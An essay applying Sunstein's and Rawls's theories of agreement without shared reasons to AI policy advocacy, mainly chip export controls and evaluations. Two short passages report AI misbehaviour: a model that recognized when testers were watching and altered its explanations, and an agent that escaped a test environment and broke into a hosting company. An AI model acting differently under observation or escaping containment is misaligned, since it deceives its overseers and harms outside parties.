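# Incompletely theorized agreements as a defense of AI advocacy that offers several reasons

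## One policy supported for several reasons

Proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often draw support from people who disagree about what makes it dangerous. Some fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Others want the same rules to secure military advantage, protect consumers or keep children safe. Multi-rationale advocacy means promoting one policy with different reasons for different audiences or allies. One defense of the practice, drawn from legal and political theory, is that people who have to act together need to agree on what to do but not on why. Critics reply that an advocate who gives lawmakers only the convenient reason misleads them.

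Suppose an advocate at a nonprofit supports export controls on advanced AI chips, which are government limits on selling those chips to certain countries or buyers. She is a catastrophe-focused advocate, meaning that her main reason is to reduce the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster. Developers need very large numbers of chips to build the most capable AI systems, and she thinks that if Chinese developers have fewer, American developers will be able to slow down when a system looks dangerous. A defense official supports the same controls because he wants American forces to have better AI than Chinese forces. He finds talk of extinction far-fetched. The advocate writes a two-page memo to an undecided legislator, and every sentence in it concerns military competition with China. She believes everything in the memo, but she would not have worked on chip policy for that reason alone,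 and she leaves out extinction.

Her choice may be innocent, since two pages leave little room and a legislator on a defense committee will want to read about defense. It may also be tactical. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

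Real advocates have written something close to the memo. In September 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and the conservative think tank American Compass asked senators to keep the GAIN AI Act in the annual defense bill. The measure would have required sellers of advanced chips to fill American orders before selling to countries such as China. The signers cited scarcity (in late 2024, buyers had booked Nvidia's newest chips about twelve months ahead), the American lead in innovation and national security. They did not mention loss of control over AI. A year later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organizations wrote to the same Senate leaders to demand binding standards and independent testing, and warned of "plausibly existential risks to humanity." A reader cannot tell from either letter which reason motivated any particular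 signer. The contrast does not prove that anyone hid anything, since a chip shortage bears on the earlier proposal and hardly at all on the later one.

### What the three policies require

An American company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad must apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. For some chips and destinations, the Bureau starts from a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban. For others, it decides case by case and can require an outside laboratory to confirm that the chip stays within technical limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Because those limits are measurable, a seller can design a chip to fall just below them. Nvidia once cut the speed at which chips for China exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second,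 according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The controls also cover the machines and software for making chips. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer for readers concerned with AI safety, considers these restrictions more damaging to China, because a company without the best chips can still rent them through a cloud provider or link many weaker ones together.

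Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model, the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot, can do or tends to do. The developer, a government body or an outside party can run them. To test an ability, evaluators give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score the result. To test a tendency, they watch what the model does when it has a chance to break a rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of models operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes, meaning conduct the developer did not want, fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra began to recognize when testers were watching and altered its explanations, which makes good scores harder to trust. Lawmakers who require evaluations have to decide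 who runs them, at what stage, and what happens after a bad result.

Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about training runs or computing clusters above a set size. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and a cluster is a large group of linked chips. The duty by itself forbids nothing, but officials learn from the reports who is building large models. Much of its appeal is that they can know the size of a run before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Compute reporting differs from chip tracking, which concerns where the hardware is rather than what people do with it. Under one bill before Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would track the location of advanced processors and notify the government if they suspected that forbidden users had them.

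### The reasons people give

The US government puts military advantage first in its case for chip controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new rules in October 2022, it pointed to China's use of advanced chips to produce weapons of mass destruction, plan military operations and build autonomous military systems. It also cited human rights abuses, a reason that doesn't depend on China's military power. A further aim is to keep the American economic and technical lead, but some opponents of the controls argue from the same aim. The Congressional Research Service reports that they want to lift controls so that American firms become more competitive and Chinese firms come to rely on them.

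Misuse by criminals and terrorists is also a concern of export policy, because the statute covers civilian goods that have terrorist as well as military applications. But it is a better reason for evaluations. Limits on chip sales to a Chinese company do little to stop a model already sold in the United States from explaining how to make a pathogen, whereas a test can show whether it will. Protecting consumers and children is also a reason for evaluations but hardly one for export controls, since a parent worried about chatbots has little reason to care where Nvidia ships its processors. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies all signed the 2026 letter, whose signers accused AI companies of releasing products that endanger users.

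Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits people set for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Fear of this used to rest mostly on argument. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, responded to this and similar incidents by forming a caucus in November. Their announcement mentioned catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security in a single sentence.

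Loss of control is an obvious reason to support evaluations, but only an indirect reason to support chip controls, which would help by allowing more time. According to Kasanmascheff's summary in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, OpenAI argues publicly that an American advantage in chips lets American developers pace their work and gives governments longer to build oversight. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that safety advocates, including his company, backed chip controls and transparency laws to "preserve optionality," and adds that such measures "are not enough." The invented advocate reasons similarly.

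### Offered and operative reasons

An offered reason is the reason an advocate gives an audience for a policy. An operative reason is the reason that moves the advocate, without which she would not support the policy. In the memo, the advocate offers military competition as the reason for the chip bill, but her operative reason is the risk of catastrophe. If she became convinced that AI could never escape human control, she would stop working for the bill. If she became convinced instead that the Chinese army had no use for the chips, she would keep working for the bill and write a new memo with a different argument.

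Some people have two reasons for supporting a policy, either of which would be enough. Under the definition, neither reason is operative on its own, because their support would survive the loss of either one. If such an advocate mentions only the military reason, she is at least offering one that would have persuaded her by itself. The harder case is the one in the memo, where the advocate sincerely believes the offered reason but isn't motivated by it.

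Outsiders can only infer which reasons actually move an advocate, and they readily do. According to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, Nvidia attacked the proposal to put American buyers first as the work of "A.I. doomers," a mocking name for people who expect catastrophe. Others suspect commercial motives behind safety arguments. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held," but he also sees companies whose commercial lead is vulnerable to cheaper rivals. On that reading, the companies offer safety as their reason but may also be protecting their market position. Neither accusation refutes an argument. If American firms are waiting in line for chips, that is true whatever Nvidia's critics privately fear. Motive matters when the audience relies on the advocate as well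 as on the argument, for instance by trusting her choice of which facts to include.

Three situations look alike from a distance.

Allies may know that they support a policy for different reasons. Suppose the defense official has heard the advocate's views on extinction, thinks them overblown and works with her anyway. Neither deceives the other. Advocates also state different reasons in public. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, said the one point he wanted senators to remember was that access to chips could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. When a ChinaTalk interviewer asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, how such a position fits with fears of an AI race, he answered that the two "aren't really opposed." Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said after meeting Amodei about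 chip sales that they had also discussed AI safety. Still, even if the official fully understands the advocate's reasons, the legislator may not know them.

In the memo as described, the advocate doesn't mention her actual reason for supporting the policy. She says nothing false about chips or about herself. The legislator may assume that military competition drives her, or may never wonder about her motive.

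*An advocate who misstates the operative reason.* Now suppose the legislator calls to ask whether the advocate's group has any other interest in the bill, and she says it cares only about the military balance. She has lied, even though every claim in the memo is still true. She could have told the same lie without being asked, by opening the memo with "our sole concern is the safety of American troops."

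### The defense in five premises

A defender of the memo has to justify silence, not the telephone call, and the argument runs as follows.

1. People can agree on a policy without agreeing on why they support it.
2. Silence about one's deeper reasons can be legitimate.
3. This holds for advocates as well as for judges and citizens.
4. The parties agree on the same policy.
5. The silence creates no false belief that matters to the decision.

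Therefore the advocate may send the memo as it stands. The argument fails if any premise fails, so each is tested separately below. The last two premises concern a particular coalition and a particular audience, so the defense could succeed for one memo and fail for another.

Agreement without shared reasons (premise 1) is common. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one form of it an incompletely theorized agreement, and the philosopher John Rawls described a related but more demanding idea, the overlapping consensus. The coalition for chip controls looks like an example. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reports that American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, writes that Warren, a Democrat,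 backs all three. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared the bills for the annual defense package, though they were not yet law. Anthropic also supports them. It is less clear that Sunstein or Rawls had lobbying coalitions in mind.

Premise 2, that silence can be legitimate, is a modest claim, since nobody lists every reason for everything. But it doesn't show that the silence in the memo is acceptable. The argument depends more than it seems to on premise 3, which moves from judges and citizens to advocates. Judges have to decide the cases before them, and citizens have to share a constitution with neighbors they didn't choose, whereas the advocate chose both her legislator and the reason she thought would persuade him.

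Asking for a yes vote on the same bill doesn't show that two people support the same policy (premise 4). The official's reason also favors building American AI faster, while the advocate wants the option of building it slower. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* raises a version of this worry. It claims that an early concern with anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a concern with China, and that policy then aimed to speed up American companies as well as hold Chinese ones back. If that is right, the two allies may want different policies.

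Whether the advocate's silence creates a false belief that matters (premise 5) depends on the legislator. If he checks the military claims with his own staff and bases his vote on them, he may have a mistaken picture of her, but correcting it would not change his vote. If he instead trusts her as someone who wants what he wants, and expects her to be content once China's army has fewer chips, he has misjudged what she will ask for next and might have voted differently had he known.

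## What Sunstein's theory permits

Sunstein worked out his theory for judges. A court with several members has to decide the case in front of it, often quickly, and its members may disagree about what liberty or equality requires. If they had to settle that disagreement first, they would decide very few cases. In his Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that they can usually leave the deeper question open and agree only on who wins and on a modest reason why. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement and thought it described most of what courts do.

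The idea behind incompletely theorized agreements is older than Sunstein's term for them. He opens with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who remarks that people agree on intermediate principles more easily than on first principles. Mill himself openly held a first principle, utilitarianism. Sunstein adds an account of what such agreements contain and defends them. He thinks judges should often avoid grand theory even when they have time for it.

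### Three kinds of agreement

To theorize a subject completely, a person must accept both a general theory and the steps that connect it to a concrete conclusion, and hardly anyone does. Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of agreement by what they leave out.

People may agree on an abstraction and disagree about its applications. They know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Many clauses in Eastern Europe's post-communist constitutions reflect this kind of agreement, as do many American regulatory statutes. Unable to agree on how strict a rule should be, legislators have told an agency to make it "feasible" or "reasonable," or to leave "a margin of safety." Officials who took no part in the agreement then decide what those words require.

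People may also agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the theory that justifies it and how it applies to particular cases. Two lawyers can hold that the government may not restrict speech unless it shows a clear and present danger. One believes this because free speech has good consequences, the other because people have a right to speak whatever the consequences. They may still disagree about whether the principle protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

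Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on a particular outcome, together with a low-level rule or standard that accounts for it. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can support for different reasons. Some believe people have obligations to species or to nature as such, others believe endangered species help keep ecosystems stable, and others hope obscure species will provide medicines. Judges can also agree to keep a precedent for different reasons. When Sunstein was lecturing, *Roe v. Wade* still protected a right to abortion, and he listed four reasons a judge might have for leaving it in place: respect for precedent, women's equality, privacy, and the belief that restrictions would do little to protect fetuses.

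"Low-level" is a relative term, like "big" or "old," and Sunstein offers no procedure for applying it. Roughly, a principle is low-level if nobody presents it as a consequence of one large theory and people with different large theories can accept it. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour clearly qualifies, because drivers, police and judges can think it sensible, and agree that a defendant broke it, without any view about why the state may punish people.

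A coalition behind a bill usually claims to agree on an outcome, but it may agree only on an abstraction. If the central clause requires "reasonable" precautions and the members have different precautions in mind, they have put off the argument about particular cases until an agency has to decide them.

Judges who agree on an outcome usually also agree on what Sunstein calls "a narrow or low-level explanation for it." Supporters of the species law might share only the thought that extinction cannot be undone, which is enough to explain why the law should act early. Each of them could give a further reason for caring, but the law does not depend on any one of those reasons. Sunstein says that courts almost always offer reasons but do not explain what ultimately supports them.

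In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (*Harvard Law Review*, 1995), Sunstein describes a limiting case he calls "full particularity," in which people agree on a result and give no reason for it. Juries do this routinely. They can return a verdict of not guilty without having to say whether they doubted the witness or disliked the law. Since any reason is more general than the result it supports, people who cannot agree on even a modest reason may still agree on a verdict.

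### How the Sentencing Commission avoided a theory of punishment

The best worked example in the lectures is the United States Sentencing Commission. Congress created it in 1984 because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. Its seven members had to write guidelines. Sunstein follows the account of Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission and later joined the Supreme Court.

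Some people urged the commission to base its guidelines on desert, ranking crimes by how bad they were and matching punishments to the ranking. But the commissioners disagreed about the ranking, and the procedure was biased toward harsher penalties. Whenever the commission reached a new crime, some member could insist that it was worse than those already on the list, and penalties would rise without anyone having decided that they should.

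Other people proposed deterrence, the view that a sentence is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. To write guidelines on that basis, the commission needed to know, for each offense, how much crime an extra six months in prison would prevent, and it had no evidence that detailed. Sunstein adds that even with that evidence, the seven commissioners would probably not have accepted deterrence as the whole purpose of punishment.

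So the commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the typical or average sentence judges had given in the past. That removed the extreme sentences, which had been the original complaint. The members gave particular reasons when they departed from the average. A commissioner who believed in desert and one who believed in deterrence could each accept the average as a starting point, since neither had to concede anything about what prison is for.

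Sunstein acknowledges a weakness in the method. Averaging removes the influence of eccentric judges but keeps any mistake that most judges shared. If courts across the country had been too harsh on one kind of offender, the guidelines would be too harsh as well. He allows that the commission may have absorbed judgments that came from "ignorance, confusion, or prejudice," and says more generally that agreement does not guarantee a good outcome. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that forbids anyone under twenty to work, and it would still be a bad rule. An advocate therefore cannot cite the breadth of her coalition as proof that her policy is sound. Sunstein claims that people can reach agreement in this way and that a legal system needs them to.

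The commission was open about all this, and none of its members had to pretend to hold another's view. Breyer published a law review article in 1988 on the compromises behind the guidelines. In a talk about the guidelines, he asked why the commission had not sat down and rationalized the whole system, and answered, "The short answer to that is: we couldn't." A judge who applied the guidelines could learn that they rested on no agreed theory of punishment, and why.

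### What the silence is for

In the 1995 article, Sunstein calls this move conceptual descent. People who are stuck on an abstract question turn to a more particular one that they can answer. The commissioners moved from the purpose of punishment to the sentence that judges usually give for robbing a bank. Sunstein also writes of the "constructive uses of silence," meaning that leaving the abstract question unanswered helps bring about the agreement.

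People who disagree about theory and look for agreement on something more specific need not go all the way down to a single case. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, its cultural agency UNESCO asked philosophers and other thinkers from many countries about the basis of such rights. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part, told a story from one of the discussions. When someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, they answered that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why." Sunstein quotes the remark in his later work, and it fits his theory, although a list of human rights is much more abstract than a court's judgment. The people in the story also knew that their reasons differed, and had agreed not to press each other on them.

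Sunstein gives seven arguments for leaving theory out. Two belong mostly to legal theory. One is that any single theory of free speech or property is too crude for the variety of things people value, and the other is that courts have to work with old decisions that no single theory would fit. The other five arguments could apply more widely.

Two of Sunstein's reasons for favoring incompletely theorized agreements are practical. Society could not be stable if every legal dispute reopened people's fundamental disagreements, so it helps to have ways of settling disputes that leave those disagreements alone. And most people, including judges, have neither the time nor the ability to work out a complete theory before they act. This second reason excuses much ordinary silence. For example, it would excuse an advocate for leaving things out of a two-page memo to a reader with ten minutes, though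 it would not explain why she chose to include one reason rather than another.

Sunstein also argues that silence can show respect. Friends who disagree deeply about the Middle East or pornography sometimes agree not to talk about it much, out of deference to the strength of each other's convictions. He thinks judges should be at least as careful. In his view, a judge who votes to uphold a right to abortion does better to avoid denying that the fetus is a human being, if she can, because the losing side may care about that more than about anything else. But he accepts that it is right to challenge a basic commitment if it rests on a demonstrable error, if it denies some people's dignity, or if a real problem cannot be solved otherwise. He adds that open disagreement can also be a sign of deep respect.

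Sunstein also defends narrow rulings for their effect on the losers, who "lose a decision, but not the world." The court has not ruled out their whole outlook, and they may win a later case with the same convictions.

Fifth, incomplete agreements leave room for moral change. Sunstein's example is the law of equality. Lawyers once found it natural to compare homosexual relations with incest, and if the courts had adopted a complete theory of equality then, they would have built the comparison into it. A later generation might find the comparison bizarre, and a narrower ruling is easier to revise when people learn something.

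Sunstein presents none of these as an argument about honesty. The arguments from stability and limited time concern the problems that disagreement causes, and a person could accept both without having a view on lying. The argument from respect comes closer, because it depends on what the parties understand about each other. Two friends who avoid the subject of abortion both know that they disagree. If one of them believed that they agreed, he could hardly take the other's silence as deference to his convictions. The argument about losers also depends on candor, though less obviously. A litigant loses only a decision if the narrow reason in the opinion is the one that will govern the next case. If the judges had privately settled on a sweeping theory and meant to apply it from then on, he would have lost far more than that decision and would not find out until later.

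### Courts and democratic arenas

Sunstein's case is strongest for judges. He thinks their role carries a presumption against high-level theory, for three reasons. First, American federal judges are not elected. Second, large theories of justice tend to call for large reforms, and courts have poor tools for carrying them out. A court can strike down a rule, but it may not see the effects elsewhere in the system and may be unable to correct them. Third, the ideal of the rule of law is supposed to protect people from judges who decide cases by their own deepest convictions.

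Sunstein does not extend the presumption to politics. In democratic arenas, he writes, "there is no taboo, presumptive or otherwise, on invoking high-level theories." He cites the Civil War, the New Deal, the women's movement and the environmental movement as cases where such theories changed American constitutional law. A campaigner stays within her role when she tells a legislature that slavery violates the equal dignity of persons, or that a technology might end human life.

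A judge who leaves her philosophy out of an opinion can say that her office requires it. An advocate cannot use this defense, because her role has no such requirement. She may still keep her philosophy to herself, since the lack of a taboo on discussing it does not oblige her to discuss it, but she needs her own reason.

A second difference is that a judge who signs an opinion takes on its reasoning. If she upholds *Roe* because courts should respect precedent, lawyers will quote her words to her when she wants to overrule some other case. Sunstein puts great weight on this pressure toward consistency, and it gives a judge's stated reason some force even if a different reason moved her. No doctrine of precedent stops a lobbyist from arguing from one reason in March and another in June. Sunstein notes a related weakness in politics generally, which is that people have fewer fixed points to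 reason from, so comparisons that would settle a legal dispute may not settle a political one.

Still, Sunstein meant the theory to apply outside courts too. He uses examples from legislatures, such as laws that protect endangered species or give workers a right to unionize. At the end of the lectures, he says that ordinary citizens also have limited time and have to live with one another, and that they should avoid unnecessary fights over fundamental commitments "more than judges" should. In a 2007 essay, "Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law," he extends the idea to legislators and political parties. The extension is plausible, because members of a party can support a minimum wage out of Christian charity, socialism or a theory about consumer demand, and they would never agree on a platform if they had to choose among these reasons.

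The lectures are less complete on cases where people can gain by misstating their reasons. Sunstein notes in a footnote that problems of strategic behavior may arise when members of a group hold different rationales and each wants his own made into law, but he puts these problems "beyond the scope of the present discussion." A small example shows how soon they arise.

Suppose three judges agree that a newspaper should win its case, and they vote on whether to base the ruling on a theory of liberty, a theory of democracy, or a narrow reading of precedent.

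| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Liberty | Democracy | Precedent |
| Judge B | Democracy | Precedent | Liberty |
| Judge C | Precedent | Liberty | Democracy |

If they vote on two rationales at a time, liberty beats democracy by two votes to one, democracy beats precedent, and precedent beats liberty. Economists call this a cycle. No rationale beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of voting. Suppose the first vote is between liberty and democracy, and the winner then faces precedent. If everyone votes sincerely, liberty wins the first round but loses the second to precedent, the rationale judge A likes least. If she votes for democracy in the first round instead, democracy wins both rounds and she gets her second choice.

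All three judges wanted the newspaper to win, but A still had an incentive to misrepresent her view, because she wanted her own rationale, or something near it, written into the opinion. An advocate for a bill may want to keep her rationale hidden because it would lose votes. Both incentives lead to a gap between the reasons a person has and the reasons she shows. The people Sunstein describes mostly lack such incentives. They disagree and settle on something smaller they can agree on, without trying to settle the rest.

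### Dworkin's objection

Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher Sunstein was mainly arguing against, doubted that judges can stop there. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who interprets all of the law as the expression of one coherent set of principles. Dworkin did not expect real judges to do all of this, but he thought they do part of it and that Hercules shows the hidden structure of their reasoning.

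Sunstein states the critic's objection well. A judge who says that case A is like case B has to rely on some principle that makes them alike, and that principle might be wrong. To find out, she has to test it on other cases, C through Z, and ask whether it is morally defensible. This draws her from a small principle to a larger one and eventually toward a general theory, a process Sunstein calls "conceptual ascent." A judge who refuses to go through it may produce areas of law that make sense separately but conflict with one another. For example, the rules on sex discrimination and the rules on disability might each be internally consistent but rest on incompatible ideas about what equality is.

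A case that Sunstein discusses for another purpose shows the difficulty. A federal statute set a thirty-year minimum sentence for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale, and a man named Smith tried to trade a gun for cocaine. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that he had "used" the gun, partly because a gun that changes hands among drug dealers is dangerous however it got there. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, partly because Smith had threatened nobody and was not the sort of person Congress set out to punish. Neither opinion contained a theory of punishment. Each gave a modest reason of the kind Sunstein recommends, but the reasons supported opposite results. Dworkin would ask why one reason should matter more than the other, and a third modest reason is unlikely to settle that question.

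Sunstein sides with Scalia. He thinks courts should not stretch a harsh criminal law to cover conduct that is plausibly different from what the legislature had in mind, at least until the legislature has considered it. This avoids a theory of punishment, but it is a fairly general view about how courts and legislatures should share power, so perhaps he has still ascended to a general theory.

Sunstein grants that there is "some truth" in the objection and gives three replies. First, judges have to treat past decisions as fixed, even those they think mistaken, whereas Hercules would have to discard many of them to make the rest cohere. Hundreds of judges wrote those decisions over many decades, and it is unrealistic to read them as the work of one mind. Second, Sunstein argues that an ordinary judge differs from Hercules in more than how much time she has. She has duties to colleagues and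 citizens who disagree with her about first principles, and those duties would give her a reason for restraint even if she had more time. Third, Dworkin finds legitimacy in principled consistency, whereas Sunstein thinks that a court gets it mainly from its place in a democratic system and that judges cannot supply it by drawing distinctions well.

Dworkin replied in a 1997 lecture, "In Praise of Theory," directed at Sunstein and the judge Richard Posner. He conceded that lawyers seldom begin with theory. In his account, they start with the problem in front of them and turn to more general theory only when someone challenges a principle they had taken for granted, but nobody can predict when that will happen. This view is fairly close to that of Sunstein, who also lets judges use more ambitious theory when they cannot otherwise decide. But according to The New York Review of Books, Dworkin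 was still defending his theory against Sunstein and others in his later book *Justice in Robes*.

Dworkin seems right that nobody can promise to stay at the lower level. Sunstein comes close to admitting this about his own project when he says in his closing pages that the defense of incompletely theorized agreements "cannot itself be incompletely theorized." But Dworkin's objection weakens the claim that the practice is self-sufficient more than it weakens the practice itself. People do agree on outcomes without a shared theory, and the agreement often holds until a hard case comes up. Dworkin adds that they may then have to give their reasons. Maritain's delegates agreed on condition that no one asked them why, but in a court or a legislature someone eventually asks that question.

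### Omitting a reason and inventing one

A conservationist might want the endangered species law because she thinks people owe something to other forms of life, but mention only medicines when she writes to a legislator. She believes what she writes, since plants have yielded useful drugs. She is in the same position as the advocate with the memo about chips.

Each of Sunstein's three groups of supporters has its own reason, and he doesn't discuss a member of one group who argues from another group's reason, as she does. His definitions still allow it. The hope of new medicines is a modest consideration that fits many large theories, including hers, and she accepts it as a point in the law's favor. His account doesn't require people to disclose the foundation of their view or to offer the reason that matters most to them. If she had to justify her letter using only Sunstein's theory, she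 could say that she left out the philosophy and gave a true reason for a law that she and the legislator could both support. Sunstein would probably not object, but that doesn't settle what the legislator is entitled to know.

Now suppose she writes, "I support this bill because of the medicines, and for no other reason." She has replaced an unstated foundation with a false one, and Sunstein's arguments don't support that. The lie saves no time, because saying nothing would have been quicker. It shows no respect for the legislator's convictions, which she could have left alone without inventing any of her own. It also undermines the argument from moral change, which depends on people being able to revise an agreement when they learn something new. If chemists learned to make every plant-derived drug in a laboratory, the legislator would expect her to lose interest in the law. She would not,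 so he would have been watching for the wrong kind of evidence.

Stability is the only one of the five arguments that might seem to favor her, since a false reason can preserve an agreement as well as silence can, as long as nobody discovers that it is false. Sunstein does not draw that conclusion, and it would be strange to draw it from his work, because every agreement he praises could survive the parties' learning what the others really think. The commissioners, for example, knew they disagreed about punishment when they settled on the average.

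## What Rawls's overlapping consensus adds

Sunstein explains how people who disagree about theory can still agree on how to decide a case. He says less about how firmly each of them will stick to the agreement. Two judges may sign the same narrow opinion, one because she thinks it is right and the other because he lacks the votes for the ruling he prefers. The second judge will abandon the opinion as soon as he has the votes.

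That difference is central to an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same political conception of justice, each on moral grounds found in their own wider outlook. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can hold together for generations when its citizens disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of life. He expected the disagreement to last, because free institutions encourage it and only an oppressive state could suppress it.

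Rawls calls an outlook a comprehensive doctrine if it covers what is valuable in life and how to live, and so guides much of a person's conduct. Catholicism and utilitarianism are both examples, since utilitarians apply the same principle to a friendship and to a tax code. No comprehensive doctrine can be the public basis of a constitution, because too many citizens reject each of them. Self-interest can't be the basis either, because interests shift. Rawls instead proposes a political conception of justice, which is a moral view about only a society's main institutions. In its liberal form, it lists basic rights and liberties, gives them priority over other aims, and requires that everyone have the means to use them. People can work it out from ideas already familiar in a democracy, such as that citizens are free and equal.

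### Consensus and truce

Rawls gives a model case with three parties. A religious believer supports freedom of conscience because her faith teaches that belief must be free. A follower of Kant or Mill supports it because he values autonomy or individuality in all areas of life. Another citizen has no single system behind his politics but thinks the values of a just constitution normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three reach the same principles from different premises.

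Citizens in an overlapping consensus agree on a moral view, and each affirms it for moral reasons rather than as a bargain. So they will not withdraw their support when their own side grows stronger. A believer who supports religious freedom in this way would still want others to worship as they pleased if her church came to include nine citizens in ten.

A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power or interests favors keeping it. Rawls's typical example is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. They draft it so that both know neither would gain by breaking it, but each stays ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century accepted toleration on similar terms. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They put up with each other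 where neither could win, and either would have ended toleration if it had become dominant.

The Catholic Church gave up that position four centuries later. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) recounts how the Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that all people have a right to religious liberty, whatever their faith. The Jesuit John Courtney Murray said this removed a long-standing ambiguity, in which the Church asked for freedom where Catholics were a minority and privilege where they were a majority.

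A party can support a principle for sincere moral reasons and still not belong to an overlapping consensus. In the 1987 article, Rawls doubts that utilitarians can belong to one, at least without revising their view somewhat. They support equal liberty because they think it produces the most welfare, and he sees no assurance that suppressing a few people's liberty would never produce more. Their support therefore depends on the result of a calculation.

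A truce can also develop into a consensus. Most people's outlooks are loosely organized, and they may come to value a constitution for what it does before they ask whether it follows from their religion. If they later find a conflict, they may adjust their religious beliefs. Trust grows as they see others doing their part. When Rawls took this argument into Lecture IV of *Political Liberalism* (2005, first edition 1993), he added a stage between the truce and the full agreement, which he called a "constitutional consensus." He had in mind a process that takes generations, longer than most lobbying campaigns.

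### Whether a chip rule can be the object

Sunstein warned against conflating the two theories. In a footnote to his lectures, he grants that both aim at stability among people with diverse outlooks, but says that he is mainly interested in people who disagree about general principles and agree on particular cases. He says Rawls is more interested in people who disagree about particulars and can agree on abstractions. For example, two senators might share a belief in equal liberty but vote on opposite sides of every bill about chips. This would be an ordinary result under Rawls's theory, but under Sunstein's the senators would have failed to agree.

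Chip rules and reporting thresholds are particulars, and each contains a number that officials will want to revise as hardware improves. Citizens in an overlapping consensus, by contrast, treat certain principles as fixed. Rawls says that equal liberty of conscience is off the political agenda, meaning that it is no longer a proper subject for majority vote. He contrasts it with questions that have to stay in politics, such as policy on the use of nuclear weapons. If nuclear policy stays on the agenda, export controls on processors surely do too.

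Rawls comes closest to claiming that allies need not share reasons when he quotes the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who argues that Muslims can support constitutional government on Islamic grounds while others support it on secular ones. As long as all accept its principles and rules, An-Na'im writes, "each may have his or her own reasons for coming to that agreement." Rawls calls this a perfect example of overlapping consensus. But the agreement concerns a constitution that treats men and women, and believers and unbelievers, as equals, and An-Na'im made his Islamic reasons public in a book.

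A shared principle cannot explain why the chip bill's supporters agree on the bill if its opponents hold that principle too. A defender of the memo might propose a more general principle that the advocate and the defense official perhaps both accept, such as that a government must protect its citizens' lives. This is closer to an overlapping consensus, since Rawls counts the common defense and the general welfare among political values. But Nvidia's executives, who oppose the bill, presumably accept it too.

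Rawls allows for agreements like theirs. He says people can often reach "a working consensus" within the framework of a just constitution because their interests happen to converge. Only the framework needs support on moral grounds, so a coalition for a chip bill may simply be a bargain, provided its members accept the procedures under which the bill might fail.

This removes most of the analogy's moral weight. An advocate can't claim that her coalition has the standing Rawls gives to an agreement on equal liberty. She can still use the logical point that different premises may support the same conclusion. She can also ask, as Rawls did of the Catholics and Protestants, what each side of her coalition would do if it no longer needed the other.

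### What people may leave unsaid

In his later work, Rawls turned to what citizens should say to one another. In a 1998 letter to his publisher, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, he called his 1997 essay "by far the best statement I have written" on the subject. Public reason, as he uses the term, is reasoning from political values that other free and equal citizens could reasonably be expected to accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Judges, officials and candidates have a moral duty to justify their positions this way when constitutional essentials or matters of basic justice are at stake. The duty does not apply to what Rawls calls the background culture of churches, universities and associations. An advocate at a nonprofit usually belongs to that culture, although she writes to people outside it.

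Even those who have the duty may bring in religion or philosophy whenever they like, provided that in due course they also present political reasons sufficient to support the same policy. Rawls calls this condition the proviso. He leaves open whether "in due course" means that day or much later, and exactly who must present the reasons, but he asks people to act in good faith. He thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met the condition because, however much they stressed the religious roots of their views, they were defending liberties that others could defend without religion.

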